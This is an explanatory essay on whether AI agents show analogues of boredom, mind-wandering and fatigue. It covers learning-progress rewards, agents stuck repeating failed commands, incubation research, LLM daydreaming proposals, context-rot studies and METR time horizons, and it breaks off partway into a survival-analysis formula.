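An agent rewarded for surprise ends up watching the television, while one rewarded for learning progress works on the puzzle. Once it has mastered the puzzle, the puzzle, like the television, gives it no reward, and it has to find something else to learn.

The learning procedure needs no separate mechanism for boredom. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.4 from the puzzle room and moves this estimate halfway towards the latest reward after each visit. When the rewards stop, its estimate falls to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, until it expects more reward somewhere else. Schmidhuber discussed boredom in another 1991 paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*.

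Schmidhuber tested the improved system in an artificial environment where some outcomes were random. The system could do better than earlier ones, which trained their world models by methods such as random search and took no account of how reliable their predictions were.

Rewarding progress also has problems. Errors vary by chance, so the static may look easier one minute than the last, and the agent has to average over many visits to see that it isn't learning. In some subjects an agent makes no progress at first, and it may leave just before it would have begun to understand. Progress doesn't measure importance either, since an agent could keep improving for years at memorising telephone directories. People have some protection against this because, on Westgate and Wilson's account, a pointless activity is boring even when it holds their attention.

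### Agents that repeat themselves

A language model with fixed weights can't earn a reward for learning progress, because it isn't learning in that sense. An agent built on it can still make progress on a task by adding useful information to its context, and it can fail to detect that this progress has stopped.

Suppose an agent runs a command that fails. The fault may be temporary, in which case each new attempt has a 50% chance of working, or permanent, in which case none will. At the start there is an 80% chance that the fault is temporary. The agent could also try another method, which takes the same effort and has a 15% chance of success.

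| Failures so far | Chance that the fault is temporary | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 6% |

The agent should switch after the fourth failure, because the other method is then more likely to work. Trying again after one failure was sensible. An agent that ignored its failures would keep estimating a 40% chance and never switch.

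Each failure adds an error message to the context, so the agent has the information that should lead it to switch. But a language model is also trained to continue text, and a context that contains the same command five times in a row resembles text that repeats it a sixth time. Whether the model responds to the errors or continues the pattern depends on its training.

The harness can make this worse. If it clears the record of failed attempts along with old tool results, nothing in the context discourages the model from repeating them. In the extreme case, the harness restores exactly the same context after every failure, and a model at temperature zero picks the same action each time unless rounding differences change the output.

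A person whose command kept failing would usually get fed up. They might give up too early, but they wouldn't run it a thousand times. An agent that did, with each call to the model processing 20,000 tokens, would process 20 million tokens and achieve nothing. Developers can prevent this by limiting the number of steps or by having the harness detect repeated commands.

A simple limit on identical commands can miss a stuck agent that changes a file name each time, and can wrongly stop one that checks every minute whether a long job has finished. A better check would measure progress, for example whether more of a program's tests pass now than an hour ago.

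### Patience on dull work

An agent that sought only learning progress would make a bad radar operator. After a few minutes it would have nothing more to learn from the screen, but a missed echo matters as much in the second hour as in the first. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that robots able to get bored would be "less efficient workers, but more independent learners".

Suppose an agent has to check 10,000 invoices, and one in 500 contains an error that would lose the company $50. Checking an invoice is worth ten cents on average, and the last is worth as much as the first. By the marginal value theorem, the agent should therefore continue until something better than ten cents an invoice comes along. Rerunning the broken command, by contrast, gains nothing. A person can find the two jobs equally tedious and may abandon either one out of boredom.

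The clerk's boredom could still be useful if it made them look for a quicker way to check invoices. At a minute each, the job takes about 167 hours. A two-hour search with a 10% chance of halving this time would save more than eight hours of checking on average. A patient agent that never considers other methods would miss this saving. It needs some way to estimate the value of looking, as in the formula for unfamiliar options, but that estimate need not depend on how much it is learning.

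An agent that has to choose its own learning tasks needs such a signal more than a language model in training does. Developers usually choose a language model's training material, so it is up to them to leave out text that the model already predicts perfectly and strings of random characters that it will never predict.

### A stopping rule and a feeling

A limit of four failed attempts is a stopping rule. It ends an activity under certain conditions, as boredom often does, but a line of code can do this without anyone feeling anything unpleasant.

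Whether a more elaborate rule would count as boredom depends on the definition. On Danckert and Elpidorou's account, an agent that can be bored needs a desired level of engagement and a way to monitor its current level and compare the two. A harness could do something similar with expected and actual progress on a task. They think their account could apply to machines because it doesn't tie boredom to any particular state of the nervous system. Such a harness would have at least a partial functional analogue of boredom, a state that plays the same causal role whether or not anyone feels it. But they also describe boredom as an affective experience, and Eastwood and colleagues make unpleasantness part of the definition. Code that compares two numbers gives no reason to think that the harness feels anything unpleasant. A language model's statement that it finds a task tedious is a different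 case, because it may reflect training text in which people complain about tedious tasks.

Feelings also affect behaviour in ways that a simple rule doesn't. Boredom with one task can come from looking forward to another, as it did for the students waiting for their video. It can also lead people to break rules. When Wilson and colleagues asked people to sit and think at home, 32% admitted to cheating by getting up or doing something like checking their phones. A stopping rule applies only where a developer puts it, and the developer can change it by editing a number. People who want to be less bored have to make the task easier or harder, find a reason to care about it, or do something else.

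## Does a system that runs only when prompted miss out on mind-wandering?

Bored people often let their minds wander. A language model computes nothing between calls, so it can't do this. Whether it misses anything depends on what people gain from mind-wandering.

### How often minds wander, and what it costs

Killingsworth and Gilbert's *A wandering mind is an unhappy mind* (2010) used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments what they were doing, what they were thinking about and how they felt. People were thinking about something other than their current activity in 46.9% of the samples. The analysis covered 2,250 people aged 18 to 88 (Medical Xpress, *Study finds the mind is a frequent, but not happy, wanderer*, 2010). iPhone owners who volunteered in 2010 weren't typical of everyone. Dull activities alone can't explain the figure, because minds wandered at least 30% of the time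 during every activity except sex (Bower, *Many unhappy returns for wandering minds*).

Killingsworth and Gilbert found that people felt worse when their minds wandered to neutral or unpleasant topics than when they concentrated on what they were doing. A bad mood can also make the mind wander, but their analysis suggested that the wandering came first. Something else, such as a worrying phone call, could still set off the wandering and then lower the mood.

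Mind-wandering also causes mistakes. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, cite evidence that people whose minds wander often while reading understand less of the text. During a long watch, daydreaming can make a person miss signals, just as looking away can.

The default mode network is a set of brain regions active when a person has nothing in particular to do. Scientific American's *Escape from the Insipid* describes research at Dartmouth College suggesting that this network may generate wandering thoughts.

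### Does time away from a problem help?

Psychologists use the term incubation for setting a problem aside and returning to it later. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that breaks helped overall. Breaks helped more on tasks with many possible answers than on puzzles that depend on a single insight. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. Demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit. For word puzzles, an easy activity worked better than rest.

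*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average effect of d = 0.39 across 52 studies, which means that a random person who took a break would do better than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the early estimate for ego depletion was larger and shrank almost to zero in big replications.

Evidence that breaks help doesn't show that mind-wandering is the reason. In a 2012 experiment by Baird and colleagues, described by Du and colleagues, participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, took a break and tried again. During the break, one group did an easy matching task, another did a harder task that involved remembering the previous word, and a third sat quietly. A fourth group had no break. Only the group with the easy task improved, which fits the idea that easy work lets the mind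 drift back to the problem. But sitting quietly should allow even more mind-wandering, and that group didn't improve.

Later experiments mostly did not find the benefit. Smeekens and Kane interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, and found no link between mind-wandering and later performance. Steindorf and colleagues (2021) and Murray and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of easy task as Baird and colleagues and found no advantage either.

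Du and colleagues then tested 85 people. After a 15-minute break, participants gave 10.5 uses on average for a brick and a plastic bottle, compared with 7.7 before it. Those whose minds wandered more didn't improve more. Every participant had a break, so the gain may have come from trying again. After seeing the results, Du and colleagues suggested that their participants had concentrated too hard on the easy task to benefit, since they got 96% of it right, compared with 87% in the 2012 experiment.

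The evidence is slightly better for problems with one right answer. In a 2015 experiment by Tan and colleagues, people who discovered a hidden rule after a break had reported more mind-wandering during the break. Du and colleagues found that people who noticed their minds wandering improved more on the easiest word puzzles (r = 0.39), but there were only two such puzzles.

### Why a break might help

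There are at least four possible explanations, which predict different things about the best kind of break.

| Explanation | What happens during the break | When the break should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a wrong approach | A misleading first idea loses its hold | When the first idea was bad |
| Unconscious work | The search continues outside awareness | When other activities leave enough mental capacity free |
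| Chance cues | Something the person sees or remembers fits the problem | When surroundings are varied |
| More time | The person keeps thinking about the problem deliberately | When there is nothing else to do |

The advantage of easy activities over rest counts against deliberate thinking as the explanation, because people at rest have the most time for it. The advantage is also hard to explain by unconscious work. The finding that demanding activities reduce the benefit counts against forgetting, since those activities should help people forget. But Liu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the activity made no difference, which weakens both arguments.

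Some versions of the forgetting account also make conflicting predictions about break length. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *The incubation effect of creative thinking* that if a wrong assumption disappears suddenly once attention moves elsewhere, the length of the break shouldn't matter, but if the assumption fades gradually, longer breaks should work better.

### What changes for a model between calls

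Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, calls it a category error to compare a new session with incubation, because a model's next answer doesn't depend on how much time has passed. A new session instead changes the text the model works from.

Song is right about time, but the comparison is still somewhat useful. If breaks help people by weakening a wrong idea, deleting the text that contains the idea from a model's context could do the same for the model immediately. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how an early choice that stays in the context can keep narrowing a model's ideas.

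Deleting text can't remove a preference that comes from the weights. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models asked for new ideas kept returning to familiar ones. Asking for "wild, bold, surprising" ideas and telling the models to avoid common categories helped moderately, but the ideas remained similar.

### A proposal for daydreaming

Gwern Branwen's 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming* tries to explain why language models knew so much but had apparently made no major breakthrough. Gwern suggests that models lack the background thinking that gives people sudden ideas, and describes a program that could supply it. The premise that models had made no major breakthrough is now outdated, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

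The program picks two random items from a store of facts or notes. It prompts a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious, for example whether they represent the same problem in different fields. A second model call scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program saves the good results in the store, so it can later combine them with other items.

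A store of 10,000 notes contains about 50 million pairs, and each new note adds another 10,000. The program would therefore never run out of material, but most of its work would be wasted. Gwern guesses that this background work would cost at most 20 times as much as the work users ask for, and calls the extra cost the "daydreaming tax". The guess rests on a loose comparison with the human brain. Gwern also writes that a good system might cost 100 times as much per task as the model alone, so both figures are very rough.

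The critic also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. Out of a million pairs, it would accept 90 good ideas and 9,999 bad ones, so somebody would have to read about 112 accepted ideas to find each good one. The bad ones would also enter the store and become material for later ideas. Gwern argues that recognising a good idea is easier than having one, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. That is plausible for puns and for mathematical proofs that a program can check, but less so for a hypothesis that takes a year to test.

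Restricting the search to topics the user cares about would make it cheaper, but Gwern points out that the most valuable connections may be between the least related things. Few users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. The essay suggests that developers could pay for the daydreaming themselves and use the results to train smaller models.

### Agents with nothing to do

A simpler approach is to run an agent without giving it a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each three times for ten cycles. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which the harness included in the next cycle. It could also save notes in a database and send messages to a human operator.

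None of the agents stayed idle. In seven of the 18 runs, including all those with GPT-5 and o3, they gave themselves projects. One o3 agent began with ant colonies, invented a variation on a search method based on ant trails, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but it found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, agents experimented on themselves. One predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead. In the other seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, they wrote philosophically about their own nature.

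No agent asked for more abilities or complained about its situation. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and doesn't claim that the agents were self-aware. The instructions also encouraged these results by describing an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles, and by having it choose what to explore. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike.

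The harness called these agents again after every response, so they weren't really running without prompts. Other harnesses do this on a schedule. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of how ideas spread between agents, an automated message wakes the agent and tells it to continue its task or find one. Another version is based on the "heartbeat" prompt for agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

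Some designers have their systems use spare time for particular kinds of thinking. Su (2026), in *Simulating Human Cognition*, describes a regular signal that prompts a scheduler to choose among planning, criticism, recall and "dreaming". Su reports that the scheduler learned from past records when to use each, but good timing doesn't show that the dreaming produced better ideas. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes agents that draft possible next steps while they wait for a result, then choose or revise one when it arrives. This preparation is useful, but the agents are still thinking about their current task.

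Systems with dreamlike names may do something ordinary. In *ReMIND* (2026), the "wake" and "dream" stages use the same prompts about pairs of concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot cards, and differ only in temperature. *Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) proposes generating strange stories at night or in idle periods, with looser fact-checking.

### Can a schedule replace a wandering mind?

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tested which parts of such a system make a difference. The experiments used base models, which continue text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. Each model started from one sentence and had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Another model then scored short passages on a scale from 0 to 10.

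| Method | Surprise | Connection between distant ideas | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Penalty for repeating words | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Same penalty, and a new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Elaborate system with monitoring and a judge | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

Without intervention, the main model soon got stuck, in one case repeating "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens. The program introduced new subjects by inserting opening phrases such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," which worked about as well as the elaborate system or better. Inserting the original sentence or part of the model's earlier text was no better than not intervening.

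The high score for connection is misleading. The program cycled through four phrases, and the model often copied what it had written after the same phrase earlier. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens, so it sometimes credited old text as original. Without the copied passages, new subjects still added about 1.2 points for surprise, but their benefit for connection fell from 2.4 points to 0.7. None of the methods produced a document that was coherent as a whole.

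Ono Filho also tried the interruptions on packing items into containers as they arrived, a problem where a program could check the answers. The model produced three to four times as many valid, distinct methods, but the best was no better than before. Chance cues therefore seem to give base models more variety without improving their best ideas, though assistants with further training may respond differently.

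A scheduled loop can supply random cues, clear old text and give the model more time. If unconscious work only means searching for an answer without interrupting the main task, the loop can also do something like it by running the search in a separate instance.

The loop also needs a list of unsolved problems. A person who has worried about a problem for weeks may recognise the answer in something unrelated, but a new instance will not be looking for it unless the harness includes the problem in its context. The list would also reduce the computation. Comparing 20 open problems with 10,000 notes takes 200,000 calls, while comparing every pair of notes takes 50 million. At 2,000 tokens a call, that is 400 million tokens instead of 100 billion. But the smaller search would find only answers to problems already on the list.

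## Why do language models do worse as their context fills?

Language models tend to use information less well as their context grows, long before the context window is full. Researchers call this long-context degradation, or context rot. Several recent models have windows of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, so a harness often has room to include every note, open problem and earlier attempt in an agent's context. But including everything can make the agent use that information less well.

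### One hidden sentence

The early tests, called needle-in-a-haystack tests, hid a single fact in a long text. In November 2023 Greg Kamradt put a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco into a long document, then asked a model what the best thing to do there was. He tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, which had unusually large context windows for the time. As the journalist Timothy Lee (2025) recounts in *Context rot*, both did worse as the document got longer, especially when the sentence was near the middle.

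Nelson Liu and colleagues found the same weakness that year in *Lost in the Middle*. They tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, on answering questions from a set of documents and looking up values in a list. According to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy was highest when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the context, and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle.

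By March 2024 newer models were much better at finding a single sentence hidden in a long text. Researchers at Adobe then made the test harder by removing the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In one example from Lee, the sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. When the text grew to 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 70% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88% to 30%. Accuracy fell further when the question named Saxony, the state that includes Dresden, which added another step.

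### Chroma's 18 models

The term "context rot" came from a commenter on the forum Hacker News in June 2025. A month later Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, made the term widely known with *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

In one set of tests, Chroma hid sentences in collections of essays or scientific papers, at eight text lengths and 11 positions. All the models did worse as the text grew, and they got worse faster when the hidden sentence had less in common with the question. They had mostly answered the same questions correctly in short texts, so the questions weren't too hard. Unlike in *Lost in the Middle*, the position of the sentence made little difference.

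Chroma also added distractors, sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The models had to find the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One distractor gave a college professor's best advice, and another gave the classmate's worst. A careful reader could rule out both, but a single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the drop grew as the text got longer.

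Of the model families tested, Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers, because they often said they couldn't find the answer when they were unsure. GPT models gave the most, often confidently. An accuracy score counts both wrong answers and missing answers as failures, but someone relying on the answer would usually rather be told that the model didn't know.

The same caution hurt Claude models in a test on chat histories. Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations, once with the whole history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the roughly 300 tokens that were relevant. Every model did better with the short version, and the gap was largest for Claude models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both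 versions but did not close the gap.

Chroma's simplest task was to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it. Models got worse at this too as the text grew. The score was based on the number of edits needed to correct the copy, relative to its length, so it would not have fallen if models had made errors at a constant rate per word. Some models kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit.

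All 18 models found the hidden sentence more easily when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may affect how models distribute their attention, but doesn't claim to know why.

Chroma might benefit commercially if developers searched for relevant passages instead of giving models everything, but it published its code so that others could check the results. A bigger limitation is that adding text changes the context's content as well as its length. Chroma's tests therefore show that models do worse with more text around the answer, but not how much of the loss comes from length alone.

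### The same information in pieces

Models can also lose track in conversations much shorter than their context windows. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems, and split each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

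In one example, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The user first asks how long it will be before he is ready, then adds that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will get three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the models got an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they got the full instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces together in a list, performance averaged 95.1% of its level with the full instruction, so splitting up the instructions had lost little information. Most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns, with the models replying in between.

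They tried two remedies with two models on four of the tasks. In one, the user repeated everything in a final turn. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every turn.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
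| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The models scored 14 to 18 points lower with a final turn that repeated everything than with the list, though both contain the same information. The main difference is that the context still includes the earlier conversation, with the model's own replies. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers. A model that has already written "three hours" may adjust that answer when it should start again.

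The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Their best attempts at each instruction were only 16% worse on average, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

The simulated users never warned the model that more information was coming, as a real person might. But the scoring was generous, because a correct answer at any turn counted as a success. Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes an update by Laban's team in which the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Despite the "too long" in its headline, the tests compared ways of delivering the same information, not chats of different lengths. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports losses of up to about 30% when users change what they want partway through.

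### Long searches

Failed attempts also pile up when an agent searches the web for a hard-to-find answer. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, using the open-weight models GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. The agents could take up to 100 turns and had context windows of at least about 200,000 tokens.

Accuracy dropped sharply as the context grew. When a short search failed, the agent usually gave a confident wrong answer. In longer failed searches, it more often gave up or gave a wrong answer that it had called uncertain in its reasoning, even though much of the context window was unused. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, Qwen3.5 did one or the other in 53% of its searches and GLM-4.7 in 58%.

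Harder questions lead to longer searches, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that long contexts cause failure. But agents also gave up or answered uncertainly on questions that the same model got right at least 80% of the time. With GLM-4.7, Xia and colleagues found that these endings were generally more common in searches with more failed attempts, even among searches of similar length. Telling the agents to keep searching barely helped, lowering GLM-4.7's rate of these endings on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

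Changing the context helped more. The researchers compared seven methods, which either summarised the context (compaction), deleted old tool results, or passed parts of the work to other agents that reported back only a summary. Delegation worked best for Qwen3.5, raising its accuracy on BrowseComp from 35% to 54%, but it also raised the average number of tool calls per question from 22 to 57. GLM-4.7 did better with compaction, and delegation helped it least of the seven methods.

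But preventing agents from giving up didn't always lead to a right answer. When Qwen3.5 summarised its context at 32,000 tokens, the share of searches that ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer fell from 53% to 2%, but 38% ended with no answer, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. When it summarised at 64,000 tokens instead, the share ending in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer rose to 20%, while accuracy went from 46.6% to 45.0%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

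Another remedy is to filter the model's attempts without changing its context. Xia and colleagues ran eight separate searches for each question, discarded those that ended with the model giving up or unsure, and chose an answer from the rest. This raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points compared with choosing from all eight.

Shortening the context can make performance worse. On the agent tasks in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), performance fell as the number of steps grew, and compressing the context made it fall faster.

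### How a relevant token loses weight

One possible cause of context rot is that a transformer's attention weights always add up to one, so each extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than each of n distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is

e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + n)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the weight is 75% with 1,000 distractors and 3% with 100,000. Raising the relevant token's score restores the weight.

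| Distractors | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

This is called dilution. To offset a context 100 times as long, a relevant token's score needs an extra lead of only about 4.6, because a token's weight depends exponentially on its score. A model could learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, or its designers could multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the context. With 100,000 distractors, multiplying by about 1.6 would be enough. The loss is therefore avoidable, unless the model's scores can't rise above a certain level, in which case a long enough context will still cause dilution.

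In practice the distractors don't all have the same score. If 100,000 tokens each score 20 points below the relevant one, together they get about 0.02% of the attention weight, but ten near-copies of the relevant token that score 1 point below it get 79%. On this account, the content of the extra text can matter far more than its length.

Yinuo Liu (2026) tested this on five small open models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. One model stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, numbers or a repeated sentence around the statement. When Liu filled the same space with other statements about secret codes, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

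Most of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. But Liu wrote them in the same form as the true statement, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which code was right. With one conflicting statement, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. The test therefore exaggerates how badly models handle competing material. Chroma's distractors, which a reader could rule out, are better evidence that such material hurts performance.

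Liu also measured how much attention weight the models gave to the true statement. This explained 35 to 58% of the variation in performance, while context length explained 2 to 8%. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention weights would change performance, so the result shows only a correlation.

The same kind of interference can affect an agent at work. After a day of programming, its context may contain ten versions of the same file, nine of them out of date. The old versions interfere with its recall of the current one much more than the same amount of unrelated text would.

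### Distance and training

Attention scores also depend on where tokens are. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are.

*Lost in the Middle* found that models did well on information at the beginning of the context and worse on information in the middle. *The Cognitive Divergence* attributes this effect to attention scores shrinking with distance. But the question usually comes at the end of the context, so if distance were the only cause, models would do worst on information at the beginning, which is furthest away.

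Unfamiliar token positions are a separate problem. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by hiding the extra tokens from the attention mechanism while keeping the other tokens in their original positions. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone does harm. When Liu used the same method on the secret-code task, one model's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, but it did not fall when the same filler was visible. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that hidden tokens leave between positions, which never occur in training.

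Length can still hurt performance on some tasks. On a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary filler, and 36.0% when the filler was blank space.

Models may also get too little training on long texts. Such training takes a lot of computing because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. As Lee points out, ten times as many tokens take about 100 times as much. Long texts also provide little training in using distant information, because the next word in a novel usually depends more on the last few pages than on a detail from the first chapter.

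This could make dilution worse. If a model's training texts rarely contain more than about 1,000 distractors, a lead of 8 is enough to give the relevant token most of the weight, so training does little to increase the lead to 12.6. Training on tasks that depend on distant passages would do more to increase it.

### The "attention budget"

Lee quotes a September 2025 post in which Anthropic's researchers write that models have an "attention budget", and that every new token uses up some of it. They compare this to people's limited working memory. Treating attention as a budget is sensible advice for developers, because a longer context costs more to process and may contain distractors.

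The word "budget" is misleading because a budget runs down with use, and attention weights don't. If a developer removes the distractors, the relevant tokens regain their weight in the next calculation, with no recovery period.

The phrase also encourages people to count tokens, but how strongly each token competes matters more. In the earlier example, ten near-copies took almost 4,000 times as much weight as 100,000 irrelevant tokens. A developer who considered only token counts might delete a long, harmless log file and keep nine outdated versions of a document because they were short.

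A better comparison is an election with a fixed number of votes. A new candidate can take votes from the others, but a candidate nobody supports takes none, and every election starts with the full number of votes.

### What has improved

In 2025, Lee expected AI companies to run into fundamental limits of the attention mechanism relatively soon. Since then, models have become much better at finding information in very long contexts. Companies often measure this with MRCR v2, a test that uses a long conversation containing several similar requests. The model has to reproduce the response to one of them, such as the third, and the other responses act as distractors.

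Most of the scores below come from the companies themselves. R&D World, a trade publication, reports Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The technology site All Things How compares the next two Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores in the last two rows. The context lengths differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

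| Model | Shorter context | Longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 tokens | 26.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% at 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |

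Progress hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 4.7 scored far lower than Opus 4.6 on this test, although it was better at programming. This suggests that long-context skill depends partly on what developers choose to train for.

GPT-6 Astra's scores, published in September 2026, are strong evidence that a model need not lose its ability to find information early on as its context fills. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a lasting problem with long contexts, though he notes that OpenAI reported the benchmark results itself. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

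Leading models also do well on long searches. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%. In the study by Xia and colleagues, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 scored about 35% on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions without context management. Some of that difference may come from the software around the leading models, since better context management alone raised Qwen3.5's score to 54%.

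## Do AI agents fail more often the longer they work?

On a long job, an agent has to find information in a full context, take hundreds of steps, notice when one has gone wrong and keep to its instructions. If agents tire as people do, they should become more likely to fail the longer they have been working.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to task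 length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can keep working. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for two hours, because agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

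Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. But its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

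METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents inside OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier.

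### What fatigue predicts

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Suppose 100 agents start a job, 20 fail in the first hour and 16 of the remaining 80 fail in the second. Fewer agents failed in the second hour, but the hazard was 20% in both hours. If 24 of the 80 had failed, the hazard would have risen to 30%, the kind of rise that fatigue would be expected to cause.

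A standard formula from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, covers all the possibilities:

success rate = 2^−(t ÷ H)^k

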